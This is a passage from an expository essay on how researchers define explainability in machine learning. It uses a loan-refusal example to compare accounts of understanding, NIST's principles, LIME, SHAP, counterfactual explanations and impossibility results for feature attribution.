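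They also say that a person understands something if and only if that person has one or several abilities related to understanding, which range from recognising content to designing something with it. Because one ability is enough, an applicant who can pick out "missed payments" from a list of factors understands the refusal, and so does an applicant who can draw up a plan to qualify next year.

Leue and colleagues include a goal in their definition, which can increase how much a person needs to understand. If the lender's goal is to help applicants qualify, only the second applicant has understood enough. In another of their examples, a man named Bob tries several times to get coffee from a smart machine and gives up. Later he gets a message on his phone saying that the machine was being cleaned. The message succeeds if the goal was for Bob to know what had happened, but it came too late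 to help him get a coffee. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) also includes a purpose in its definition, along with an audience and a language that the audience can understand. It counts a model as explainable only if an explanation is accurate and meets the purpose.

### Understanding as success

The definitions from requirements engineering define "explanation" in terms of "understand", which is itself difficult to define. Bohlender and Köhl admit this but think "understand" is easier to handle, because engineers can judge for themselves what makes them understand a system, and psychologists can study what makes other people understand it.

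In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), the philosopher Andrés Páez argues that researchers should first settle what understanding means. People explain a model or a decision to make it understandable, so researchers who cannot say what understanding a decision means don't know what their explanations are supposed to achieve.

He distinguishes knowing why something happens from understanding why. Someone who has often heard on the news that greenhouse gases warm the planet knows why it is warming. But if this is all they know, they cannot say what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped, or after a volcanic eruption as large as Krakatoa's. Similarly, the applicant who has read only the lender's plain sentence about missed payments and high debts knows why the lender refused the loan, but cannot say whether one fewer missed payment would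 have been enough.

His later chapter, *Axe the X in XAI*, adds that understanding is a success concept, meaning that a person understands a system when they can use what they know about it successfully. He draws on the philosophers Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski, for whom understanding is the ability to tell what would have happened if things had been different, and how to bring about a desired change. Repairing a system, improving it, profiting from it and gaming it are also signs of understanding. An applicant who learns that the lender's model counts only the last two years of payments, and waits before applying again, has understood something about the model, even if the lender objects.

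This account has practical advantages. An observer can test whether someone understands without guessing what is in their head. It also allows for degrees of understanding, because a person can succeed at some of these tasks and fail at others. The tests can also differ from person to person. A developer might show understanding by fixing an error, and an applicant by naming a change that would lead to approval. Páez sees no need for a single benchmark, and he would be content to speak of "understandable" rather than "explainable" AI.

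Páez also argues that an explanation can provide understanding without being strictly true. A subway map distorts the distances between stations and the paths of the tunnels, but these distortions help passengers understand the network. The map still has to show the right number of lines and stations. Páez recommends simplifying complex models in a similar way, for example by approximating a neural network with a small decision tree. An applicant could follow the branches that lead to approval and see what would have had to be different. The tree will sometimes disagree with the neural network, but Páez accepts this if the tree is "true enough" for its purpose, a phrase he takes from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. He wants such models to be as faithful as possible, with their limits stated openly, and he concedes that they can give "false assurances of comprehensibility".

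One of his reasons for giving up strict truth is weak. He argues that nobody can verify which parameters a deep network is using, because many settings would fit the training data equally well. But the lender has stored its network's parameters and can print them. A better argument for aiming at understanding is that few applicants would learn anything from the printout.

### Explainable to one person and not to another

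If explainability varies with the reader, a regulator who asks whether the lender's model is explainable cannot get a plain yes or no.

Bohlender and Köhl accept this consequence. They think the regulator's question is incomplete until it specifies what needs explaining and to whom. They expect each field to agree on standards for this, after which people could call a system "explainable" without further qualification. Drug safety also depends on the person, since the same dose can be safe for an adult and dangerous for a child, and so the label states whom the dose is for.

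Bohlender and Köhl refer to representative members of a group, who have the knowledge and abilities typical of it, so the model doesn't have to be explainable to each person. The accident symbol still explains the detour to drivers even if one of them has never learned to read a map.

But someone has to decide who is representative. A spoken explanation is no use to a deaf driver, and Bohlender and Köhl note that whether it counts as an explanation for drivers depends on whether a representative driver must be able to hear. A lender that made this decision would have a reason to define the group narrowly. It could describe its representative applicant as someone comfortable with percentages, write letters for that person, and claim to have explained its refusals to applicants in general. Chazette's definitions prevent this by naming an addressee, but then the lender would have to consider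 each applicant individually. A regulator could avoid both problems by choosing the groups itself and including the applicants who are most likely to struggle to understand.

### Certification in advance

An inspector can tell from the lender's files that a letter went out, but not whether anyone understood it. A developer who has to certify a model before release has even less evidence, because no one has read the model's explanations yet.

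The usual reply is that the developer can test the letters on people from the intended group. Sokol and Flach compare this to schools using exams to find out what pupils have understood, but acknowledge that standardised exams have critics. Bohlender and Köhl present their definition as a first step towards certificates for particular fields.

Such a test supports a weaker claim than Köhl's definition, which requires the explanation to work for *any* representative of the group. If 30 randomly chosen applicants all understand the letter, the lender can be 95% confident only that fewer than about one in ten applicants would fail to understand it. The letters also differ between applicants, and a format that works for two features may fail for nine. The lender would therefore need to test a sample of letters as well as readers. Such testing is feasible, but the certificate would have to state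 a success rate.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* acknowledges that it is hard to measure objectively whether someone has understood. It suggests measuring how much a method simplifies the model, for instance by counting the parameters that remain. A developer can do this before release without recruiting anyone. But if the lender cuts its network from 10 million parameters to 1 million, the applicant will understand the refusal no better than before. The parameter count describes only the model, so a definition that relies on it no longer covers whether the audience understands.

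### The feeling of understanding

People can be wrong about whether they understand. An applicant may be satisfied with the lender's plain sentence without understanding the decision. If the lender asks, "Did you understand our decision?", the applicant will say yes, and the lender will record a successful explanation.

This objection applies to asking people whether they understand, not to the definitions themselves, since Bohlender and Köhl state that merely thinking one understands is not enough. Páez would give the applicant a task instead. The lender could describe someone with no missed payments and a debt-to-income ratio of 1.4, and ask whether the model would approve the loan. It would not, because −2 + 2.1 = 0.1, which is above zero. An applicant who had concluded that only missed payments matter would get this wrong, however confident they felt. One yes-or-no question proves little,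 since a guesser would be right half the time, but a series of them would separate most guessers from people who understand.

A good test of understanding asks about cases that the explanation did not mention. Bohlender and Köhl suggest testing an engineer's understanding of a bug by asking her to fix it, but they warn that someone could give her the fix, which would let her repair the program without understanding what was wrong. Similarly, an applicant who has read "with one missed payment, we would have approved your loan" can repeat that answer without understanding the model.

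A good score doesn't guarantee that the explanation was right about the model. Suppose the lender's network relies on postcodes, but the lender's letters say it relies on income. If people in the postcodes the network marks down also tend to earn less, a reader who believes the letter will predict most refusals correctly. To expose the mistake, the lender would have to ask readers to predict the decision for someone whose income rises but whose postcode stays the same.

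## Definitions that also require the explanation to be true of the model

Requiring an explanation to be true of the model is the most direct way for a definition to exclude a letter that gives income as the reason when the network relies on postcodes. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report for NIST, lists this requirement separately from availability and understandability.

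### NIST's four principles

Under the Explanation principle, a system must deliver or contain evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes. The principle is deliberately broad and, by itself, "independent of whether the explanation is correct, informative, or intelligible".

In the report's summary, the Meaningful principle adds that the intended recipients must be able to understand the explanation. In the fuller discussion, a system meets the principle if the recipient *understands* the explanation. A lender that sends clear explanations in letters its applicants never open would meet only the summary's version.

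The Explanation Accuracy principle requires an explanation to correctly reflect the reason for the output, the system's process, or both. Phillips and colleagues point out that without this principle, a system could give an explanation that its audience understands but that misdescribes how the system reached its output. They also distinguish explanation accuracy from decision accuracy, which is whether the output is correct.

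The last principle, Knowledge Limits, is that a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and only when it is confident enough in its output. For example, a bird classifier given a picture of an apple should report that it found no bird.

Only the Explanation principle is required for a system to be called explainable. The others describe how the system should behave and what its explanations should be like, and a system that fails one of them "has reduced value". NIST therefore does not say that false letters make the lender's model unexplainable. People often fail the accuracy principle too. Phillips and colleagues cite experiments on "choice blindness", in which participants gave reasons for choices they had never made.

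### Five replies to one applicant

Suppose the lender's network ignores income and has refused an applicant mainly because of their postcode. The lender could send:

- a bare refusal, with no reasons;
- a garbled list of attributions, which a software bug has miscalculated and which carries codes such as "V117" instead of names;
- a printout of every parameter and operation in the network;
- a false letter, "We refused your application because your income is too low";
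- a true letter, "Your postcode counted most heavily against you. With a postcode in the next district, the model would have approved your loan."

The applicant understands both letters but not the list or the printout. The table shows which replies satisfy the Explanation principle and which also meet NIST's other requirements.

| Reply | Explanation alone | With Meaningful | With Explanation Accuracy | With both |
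|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | No | No | No | No |
| Garbled list | Yes | No | No | No |
| Full printout | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| False letter | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| True letter | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some definitions in earlier sections exclude the false letter without mentioning truth. Montavon and colleagues define an explanation as the features that contributed to the decision, and income did not contribute. For Bohlender and Köhl, the applicant has to understand the refusal, and believing the false letter prevents that. NIST's Meaningful principle does not exclude the letter, because it requires only that the applicant understand the explanation.

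A separate accuracy requirement, like the one in NIST's principles, is still useful to an inspector. The inspector can show the refusal letter to applicants to see whether they follow it, and then compare the letter with the model. Under Bohlender and Köhl's definition, the inspector has to work out what the applicant understands about the refusal, and a false belief that predicts most refusals may look like understanding.

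### What "accurate" means

Other researchers also combine truth with understanding, but they don't all mean the same thing by accuracy.

Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, describe an explanation as an "interface" between people and a decision-maker that must be both an accurate proxy for the decision-maker and comprehensible to humans. They measure a simple model's fidelity, meaning how well it imitates a black box, by comparing the outputs of the two. If a rule based on income gives the same answer as the network for 950 of 1,000 applicants, its fidelity is 95%, even though the network ignores income. The false letter could therefore come from a proxy with high fidelity, although the definition seems at first to allow only the true letter.

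The definition in *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) has a similar gap. It judges an explanation by how well people can understand its description of the system's internals (interpretability) and how accurately it describes the system's operation (completeness). An explanation is more complete if it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. The printout is perfectly complete because it contains every operation. But the false letter might help an applicant anticipate more decisions than a short true statement about one postcode would, which would make the letter more complete by this measure even though it is false.

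*Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) comes closer to excluding the false letter. It defines descriptive accuracy as how well an interpretation method "objectively captures the relationships learned by machine learning models". The network learned a relationship between postcodes and default, so a letter about income fails this standard however many refusals it predicts.

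They also require relevancy, meaning that the interpretation gives a particular audience insight into its problem. This is different from being easy to understand. A patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each want something different from the same genetic model, so an explanation that all four can follow may be relevant to only one of them.

They also require predictive accuracy, because they want to learn about the world from the model. If the network has learned a false relationship between postcodes and default, an accurate description of the network will mislead a researcher who studies borrowers. But the refused applicant still needs to know what the network did, perhaps especially if it was wrong.

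### A test for inherent explainability

The definition in *Explanation Beyond Intuition* requires an explanation to be accurate, to use understandable language and to serve a purpose, so whether the true letter meets it depends on what the letter is for. It may be enough to let the applicant challenge the decision, but it is probably not enough to help them qualify next time, because few people will move house to get a loan.

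The paper also proposes a test for models that supposedly need no separate explanation. Researchers usually take it for granted that regressions and decision trees are explainable. The test requires someone to show it, as follows:

1. Draw the model as a graph, in which each node is an input, an operation or an output and the links show where the numbers go.
2. Divide the graph into parts, and give each part an annotation, which consists of a claim about what the part does and evidence that the claim is true. For the two-input loan model, one claim could be that each missed payment adds 0.8 to the score, with the weight in the formula as evidence.
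3. Add annotations that explain how the parts combine. In the loan model, the two contributions and the starting value of −2 add up, and the lender refuses the loan if the total is above zero.
4. Check that the annotations cover every node and every combination, and that the last one covers the whole model from input to output.

A model passes if such a set of annotations exists, but it counts as *explained* only once someone has produced and verified them.

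Very large regressions have difficulty with the third step. With 10,000 features, it is easy to state what each coefficient does, but most audiences can't use the fact that all 10,000 contributions are added together. The explainer would have to sort the features into meaningful groups, such as medications and laboratory results, and explain how the groups combine. If the features don't form such groups, the regression probably fails this step.

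As a worked example, *Explanation Beyond Intuition* explains PREDICT, a model of heart disease and stroke risk that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use. The explanation has an annotation for each of the 12 predictors, four for groups of predictors and one for the whole model. One of the claims is that each extra year of age raises the risk by about 7–8%. The intended readers are academics with experience of predictive models, so the example does not show that patients could understand PREDICT.

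The paper argues less convincingly against dense neural networks, in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. A small one with 37 nodes has 336 links, which can form about 10^101 different sets. The paper concludes that nobody could find the meaningful parts among so many candidates. But researchers don't have to try every candidate, and even a network with only 100 links has about 10^30 candidates. The paper is also inconsistent about what failing the test means. It presents the test as sufficient but not necessary, so a network that fails might still be explainable. But elsewhere it defines inherent explainability as passing the test, and concludes that dense networks are not inherently explainable.

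### When detail makes an explanation harder to use

The printout is accurate but useless to the applicant, and making it readable means leaving most of it out. Phillips and colleagues acknowledge this conflict between their principles. They compare it to a neuroscience professor who describes a finding in full to a colleague, condenses it for an undergraduate and explains it differently again to friends and parents. A tornado warning gives no reason for the forecast, but its brevity helps people act quickly. NIST therefore allows some flexibility in how to measure explanation accuracy.

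The conflict is severe for large networks. Gilpin and colleagues give the example of ResNet, an image classifier that has about 50 million parameters and performs about 10 billion operations to classify one picture. They recommend judging a method by the whole range of explanations it can offer, from the simplest to the most complete. For example, a lender could let people choose between a sentence about the postcode, a list of the ten largest attributions, a decision tree with 200 branches, and the network itself.

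They also consider it unethical to use a simplified description to increase the trust of people who cannot understand its limitations. The sentence about the postcode would need to make clear that other inputs also affected the score.

The annotations in *Explanation Beyond Intuition* reduce the conflict by separating the claim from the evidence. A patient can understand that beta-blockers reduce performance anxiety by slowing the heart, while a pharmacologist checks the trials. Similarly, an applicant can read that their postcode influenced the decision most, while an auditor changes the postcode and runs the network again. This works only if someone checks the claim. The paper allows any method of verification that the intended audience considers adequate, so an audience with low standards might accept a false claim.

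Murdoch and colleagues want the explanations for different audiences to be different "yet consistent". If a full list of attributions has the postcode at the top, a letter that names only the postcode is consistent with it, but a letter that gives income as the reason is not. An explanation can leave out detail and still be true, but many explanation methods also replace the model with a simpler one.

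### Why an approximation must be wrong somewhere

Rudin (2018) writes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that "explanations must be wrong," where an explanation is a second, simpler model that imitates a black box. The lender could replace its network with an explanation that imitated it perfectly, so if the lender still needs the network, the two must differ somewhere. Even if they agree on 90% of applications, the explanation is wrong for the other 10%, and applicants cannot tell which group they are in.

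The lender, though, can run both models on every application and withhold the explanation whenever their predictions differ. But this doesn't address Rudin's more serious objection, that two models can make the same prediction for different reasons.

Her example is COMPAS, a commercial model that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS that depended on race, and alleged that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model could use race to predict COMPAS's scores fairly well even if COMPAS never used it. Rudin claims only that ProPublica's model couldn't establish whether COMPAS uses race. She would call the output of such methods "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. The false letter about income has the same fault.

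For high-stakes decisions, she recommends models that people can read directly. She reports that three rules based on age and past crimes predict re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. If the lender can find a simple model that is as accurate as its network, her argument is very strong, because the lender loses no accuracy and gets true explanations. She has not yet come across a high-stakes application that needs a complete black box. The choice is harder for tasks such as translation and image recognition, where many developers believe that neural networks are significantly more accurate.

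Her argument also doesn't cover every post hoc explanation, because some don't come from a second model. One example is "With a postcode in the next district, the model would have approved your loan." The lender can check whether this is exactly true by changing the postcode and running the network.

A true explanation can still leave out too much. Rudin shows two heatmaps of one photograph, one for the label "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". They look almost the same because they show which parts of the photograph the network uses, but not how it uses them. Phillips and colleagues quote Adrian Weller, who counts an explanation as faithful only if it doesn't hide important details. He compares this to a witness's promise to tell the whole truth. Suppose one fewer missed payment would also have changed the lender's decision. If the lender mentioned this and left out the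 postcode, it would tell the applicant nothing false but would hide the main reason for the refusal.

### Idealisation and falsehood

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends approximate explanations. He considers a model explainable to someone if it comes with an explanation that puts them in a position to understand why it made its decision. He grants that methods like LIME compute something different from the original model and sometimes give different outputs. But he argues that they can still provide substantial understanding, because scientists learn a great deal from models that are false in the same ways.

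The ideal gas law, for example, assumes that gas molecules do not interact. They do, but the law is accurate enough within known limits and easier to use than a more realistic equation. To explain why vampire bats feed hungry neighbours, biologists use a model in which the population is infinite and the bats reproduce asexually. These assumptions are plainly false, but they remove complications that would hide the advantage of returning favours.

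Fleisher gives three signs that a false assumption is a useful idealisation rather than a mistake, and he finds all of them in LIME. First, the assumption makes the model simple enough to understand, as LIME does by fitting a linear formula. Second, it marks some features as unimportant by giving them an obviously false value. When LIME greys out part of a picture, it treats that part as if it had no effect. Third, it ignores some real influences to bring out the pattern that people care about. LIME considers mainly small changes to an application, which are the ones an applicant is most likely to be able to make. Fleisher concedes that mistakes can also make a model simpler, so the model has to predict well too.

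The second sign depends on the reader. A physicist knows that molecules interact, and recognises the assumption that they don't as a convenience. But an applicant who receives a list of ten factors may conclude that nothing else affected the decision. Unless the lender states the list's limits, the same approximation can be an idealisation for the lender's statistician and a falsehood for the applicant.

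Whether an approximation misleads someone also depends on how they use it. Suppose the network adds 0.1 to the score for a first missed payment and 0.8 for a second. For two applicants who have each missed two payments, LIME gives an increase of 0.8 per missed payment.

| | Score now | One fewer missed payment: LIME / network | No missed payments: LIME / network |
|---|---|---|---|
| First applicant | 0.5 | −0.3 / −0.3 | −1.1 / −0.4 |
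| Second applicant | 1.2 | 0.4 / 0.4 | −0.4 / 0.3 |

The first applicant would correctly conclude that one fewer missed payment would have been enough. The second would wrongly conclude that a clean record would have led to approval. The lender could prevent this error by writing, "One fewer missed payment would take 0.8 off your score," which is just as simple and is true for both applicants.

Fleisher's defence does not cover the false letter. He thinks explanations consist of information about causal patterns, and one thing causes another if changing the first alone changes the second. But raising the applicant's income while keeping the postcode the same would not change the refusal. He also says that if a lender tells an applicant their income was too low, it "had better be true" that income drove the decision. Rudin would reject the letter as well. The two disagree about explanations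 that get the main influences right but not the exact calculation.

He admits that approximate explanations may rarely succeed at present. LIME and SHAP, for example, can rank different features as most important for the same decision. He claims only that nothing rules out success in principle.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) similarly defends post-hoc explanations in scientific research, provided that researchers acknowledge that the explanations are approximate and test them rigorously. This defence is less convincing for loans, because a biologist misled by an approximate explanation can discover the mistake in the laboratory, while the refused applicant has no such opportunity.

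Oh also cites mathematical results that support Rudin's position. They show that for most non-trivial models, finding an explanation that is both interpretable and faithful is NP-hard or worse, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. A lender therefore cannot expect one method to guarantee true and simple explanations for any network it might use. It can still check a particular statement, such as the one about the next district, by running the network once more.

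## Functional understanding of a model's predictions

Montavon and colleagues, like many researchers, aim for a functional understanding of a model. They want to describe how the model behaves as a black box, without explaining its inner workings or internal representations. They distinguish this from "mechanistic or algorithmic" understanding, which they place at a lower level. A lender gains functional understanding, for example, by changing an applicant's postcode and running the network again. This shows how the output depends on the input, but not which parts of the network are responsible.

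The two kinds of understanding differ in what a person learns, regardless of how much access to the model the analyst needed. Relevance propagation, for example, passes shares of the output back through every layer, so the analyst needs access to the network's internals. But the resulting heatmap shows only which pixels mattered, so its readers gain only functional understanding.

*Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) similarly separates how a model functions internally from how it behaved. Its wording is easy to confuse with Montavon's, because it uses "functions" to refer to the model's internal mechanism, while Montavon's "functional" understanding is about behaviour.

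### Two meanings of "functional"

Psychologists and philosophers draw a related distinction. In *Mechanistic Versus Functional Understanding*, Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld (2019) describe mechanistic understanding, which relies on parts and causal processes, and functional understanding, which relies on goals and purposes. For example, the mechanistic explanation of an alarm clock's beep is that a circuit has connected its buzzer to a power source, and the functional explanation is that the clock beeps to wake its owner. They build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who wrote in 1971 about predicting an object's behaviour from its design instead of its physics.

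Montavon and colleagues use "functional" in a sense closer to the mathematician's, where a function is a rule that links inputs to outputs, and they don't mention purposes. An analyst who finds that the predicted risk rises with column "V117" has some functional understanding in this sense, even without knowing what the model is for. A clerk who knows that the lender uses its model to avoid losses from default has functional understanding in Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld's sense, but may not know which facts count against an applicant.

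The two senses overlap because neither requires knowledge of the mechanism. Someone who recognises an alarm clock can predict that pressing certain buttons will make it ring in the morning, whatever electronics it contains. But knowing an object's purpose also lets a person judge how well it does its job, whereas knowing that a postcode raises the predicted risk isn't enough to judge whether it should.

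Páez, who brought Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld's distinction into explainable AI, combines the two senses by describing functional understanding of a decision as a focus on both the model's purpose and the relation between its features and decisions. This makes some psychological evidence look more relevant than it is. In one experiment, participants read about an invented plant, the narp, whose speckled pattern came from a gene and attracted butterflies. Participants who explained the speckles as a way to attract butterflies were more likely to expect similar speckles on another plant that attracted butterflies. Páez infers that functional understanding will make it easier for users to conclude that similar inputs produce similar decisions. But the participants had learned about a purpose, and the experiment did not test whether people generalise from a rule about inputs and outputs.

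People overestimate how well they understand the workings of helicopters and flush toilets. One suggested reason is that they mistake knowing what a device does for knowing how it does it. An applicant who can predict the lender's decisions might likewise wrongly think they understand how the network produces them.

### Small changes around one applicant

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed LIME, which shows how a model's output responds to small changes to a particular input. For the refused applicant, LIME would fit a linear formula to the probabilities of default that the model predicts for slightly altered versions of the application.

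A line fitted very close to the applicant adds about 19 percentage points for each missed payment and about 3.5 points for each 0.1 on the debt ratio. This is accurate for small changes, since one fewer missed payment would have lowered the model's probability by about 20 points. But for someone with five missed payments and the same debts, the line gives a probability of 119%, while the model gives 95%.

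*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes fitting the line to the log-odds instead, which avoids impossible probabilities. In the loan model, the log-odds are the score z, so LIME would recover the weights 0.8 and 1.5. But the applicant then receives numbers on a scale that few people can relate to their chance of getting a loan.

LIME's weights also depend on which altered applications the analyst happens to generate, so a second run on the same applicant may give different weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a source of uncertainty.

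### Dividing the output among the features

Shapley values, on which SHAP is based, explain why this applicant's output differs from a comparison value, such as the output for an average applicant. The idea is to start with the average applicant and switch each feature to the refused applicant's value, one at a time. The effect of a switch may depend on which features have already changed, so the method averages over every possible order. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives the formula, which in slightly different notation is

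φ_j = Σ_T [ |T|! (p − |T| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(T with j) − v(T) ].

Here p is the number of features, and the sum runs over every group T that leaves out feature j. The term v(T) is the output when only the features in T have the applicant's values. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in T come before j. With two features, this fraction is always one half.

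Take the average applicant from earlier, with one missed payment and a ratio of 0.4. The calculation needs four outputs:

| Missed payments | Debt ratio | Score | Probability of default | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 0.4 (average) | −0.6 | 35.4% | Approve |
| 2 (applicant's) | 0.4 (average) | 0.2 | 55.0% | Refuse |
| 1 (average) | 0.6 (applicant's) | −0.3 | 42.6% | Approve |
| 2 (applicant's) | 0.6 (applicant's) | 0.5 | 62.2% | Refuse |

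Switching the missed payments first raises the probability from 35.4% to 55.0%, and switching them second raises it from 42.6% to 62.2%. Both steps add about 19.6 points, so this is the feature's Shapley value. The same calculation gives 7.2 points for the debt ratio, and the two values add up to the full difference of 26.8 points.

The order of the features barely matters here, but it can matter a great deal in other cases. If a network refused only applicants who had both a second missed payment and high debts, the refusal would be attributed entirely to whichever feature came second. Averaging over both orders would attribute half of it to each feature.

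An analyst can also apply the formula to the decision itself, counting a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0. The missed payments then get a value of 1 and the debt ratio gets 0, because switching the ratio from 0.4 to 0.6 doesn't change the decision, whether it is switched before or after the missed payments. Yet the applicant would have got the loan with a ratio of 0.26. If they took the zero to mean that their debts made no difference, they would miss the change they could most easily make.

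Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties set out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Local accuracy requires that the attributions and the starting value add up to the output. Missingness requires that a feature whose value equals the comparison value get an attribution of zero. Consistency requires that if a feature contributes at least as much in one model as in another, whichever other features are present, its attribution in the first model must not be lower. None of these properties concerns what would happen if the applicant changed something.

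In practice, SHAP compares the applicant with many people instead of one. It can fill in the missing features from the whole population, or only from people who share the applicant's known values. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, by Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), calls the first version interventional and the second observational. Suppose a network relies on postcodes and ignores income, but people in the postcodes it scores lower tend to earn less. The interventional version gives income a value of zero, but the observational version can give it a nonzero value, because knowing that someone earns little makes those postcodes more likely. A lender that used the observational version could therefore send the false letter about income in good faith.

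The number of groups doubles with each added feature, so 30 features give more than a billion groups. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), exact Shapley values are NP-hard to compute in general, so software usually estimates them from a sample of groups.

### Finding the nearest approval

A counterfactual explanation describes how the input would have had to differ for the model to give another result. Wachter and colleagues write that this difference should ideally be as small as possible.

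To find one, a program searches through altered applications, discards those the model would still refuse, and keeps the closest of the rest. This requires a measure of distance. One option is to divide each change by how much applicants typically differ on that feature. If they typically differ by one missed payment and by 0.2 in the ratio, removing one missed payment is a change of 1 and lowering the ratio from 0.6 to 0.26 is a change of 1.7, so the application with one fewer missed payment is closer. But if ratios typically differ by 0.5, the same ratio change is only 0.68, and the application with the lower ratio is closer.

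A counterfactual describes only the model. Wachter and colleagues compare it to explaining why someone holds a belief that may be false. A person might trust a stranger because the stranger is a Capricorn, and would not otherwise. The star sign explains the trust even though it has nothing to do with trustworthiness. Similarly, a counterfactual about a postcode can be true of the lender's network even if the postcode has no effect on whether anyone repays.

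### The case for stopping at behaviour

An analyst can study the behaviour of any model they can run. Counterfactuals and methods such as LIME don't require the model's internal numbers, so an outside auditor can study a lender's model by submitting test applications. Companies have reasons to keep their algorithms private, such as protecting trade secrets and preventing people from gaming the system. Wachter and colleagues argue that counterfactuals can explain a prediction without disclosing the algorithm. The auditor can use the same methods if the lender replaces its neural network with another kind of model.

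Functional understanding also helps applicants respond to a refusal, because they may be able to pay off a debt but can't change the weights inside a network. Wachter and colleagues argue that applicants don't need to know the model's internal logic to contest the decision. For example, if a letter tells an applicant that one fewer missed payment would have led to approval, and the lender wrongly recorded an on-time payment as missed, the applicant has grounds to contest the refusal.

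Anyone who can run the model can test claims about its behaviour, often with a single run. People can show their understanding by predicting its outputs.

A defender can add that a network's inner workings affect an applicant only through the output. If two networks gave the same output for every possible application, every applicant would fare the same with either, even if the networks computed it differently.

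Mittelstadt and colleagues see a further advantage in local approximations such as LIME's, which they call a "do it yourself kit" for explanations. A person can use such a model to answer their own "what if" questions, while a single counterfactual answers only one. They compare these approximations to Newtonian physics, which is accurate enough for most engineering but not for GPS satellites, whose designers have to allow for relativity. Users of an approximation similarly have to know where it stops being accurate, and Mittelstadt and colleagues complain that researchers seldom test this.

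An example from Miller illustrates a weakness of linear approximations. A person believes that a creature with six legs and four wings is a bee. If they hear that it has three wings, they will probably assume that it lost one. If it has two, they may decide that it is a fly, and they will accept that it is a spider only if it has eight legs and no wings. No single number can represent how much the wings matter to this person, because that depends on how many are missing and on the number of legs.

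### What attributions cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for many kinds of model, a large attribution for a feature is no more reliable than a guess for telling whether changing that feature would help an applicant. An applicant who sees a large attribution will naturally assume that the change would help.

Their theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its average output for a comparison group. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if the model contained only that feature's effect. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature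 along a path from a baseline input to the actual one.

Two networks with one input, the applicant's savings, show why the theorem holds. Both predict a 60% risk for the applicant and an average risk of 50% for the comparison group, so completeness requires the attribution for savings to be +10 points in both. But near the applicant's current savings, each extra pound could lower the predicted risk in one network and raise it in the other. One can build such a pair by adjusting the outputs for people with much more or much less money until the averages match. Linearity extends the argument to networks with many inputs, because if a network responds only to savings, the attribution for savings must be the same however many other inputs the network ignores.

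An applicant who sees only the +10 therefore can't tell which way to change their savings. Bilodeau and colleagues express this as a limit on any rule for reading attributions. If a rule is guaranteed to recognise a rising network at least 80% of the time, its guaranteed success rate for falling networks is at most 20%. Tossing a coin and ignoring the attribution would give a success rate of 50% for each.

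The theorem holds under these conditions:

- The feature can take a range of values around the applicant's own, and the comparison group includes people outside the range that the question is about.
- The lender could have ended up with any model from a class flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and another way elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough, but linear models are not.
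- The person relies on the attribution alone and wants a rule that works for every model in the class.

The last condition is demanding, because the networks that lenders train may not be as bad as the worst possible ones. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at average performance. For one very simple family of curves and a suitable comparison group, the attribution had the wrong sign between a quarter and a half of the time.

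They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables (including one of credit applications) and three of images. For 20 examples from each dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range and checked whether the attributions had indicated if the effect would be substantial and what its direction would be. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. LIME and simple gradients, which depend only on the model's behaviour near the example, sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did much better than guessing on the images.

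These results matter because people do read attributions this way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study in which researchers analyzing cancer trials took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's survival estimate. The zero for the debt ratio in the loan example would have misled an applicant in the same way.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, argues that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated. In its simulations, the order of two correlated features with equal effects flipped about half the time, and switching to another version of SHAP did not help. In such cases, the "most important factor" that a lender reports to an applicant may have been picked at random.

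### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem applies only to what people can learn from certain attributions, so it limits functional understanding less than it may seem to. Their remedy is to query the model many times, which also relies only on inputs and outputs. In their example, an analyst wants to know whether ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, affect a model's output. If the output can't change too steeply, about 20,000 queries will detect an effect over 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this approach works best for narrow questions.

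Other researchers have tried to connect attributions to the changes people want to make. *Joint Distribution-Informed Shapley Values for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) starts with a counterfactual from an existing method and uses Shapley values to decide which of its changes to keep. It reached the same results with 26–45% of the original changes across four datasets and twelve models. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) divides the difference between an input and a chosen counterfactual among the features, moving from one to the other in small steps. The refused applicant could learn how much lower debts contributed to the improvement between their application and an acceptable one. This is closer to what they want to know than a comparison with the average applicant.

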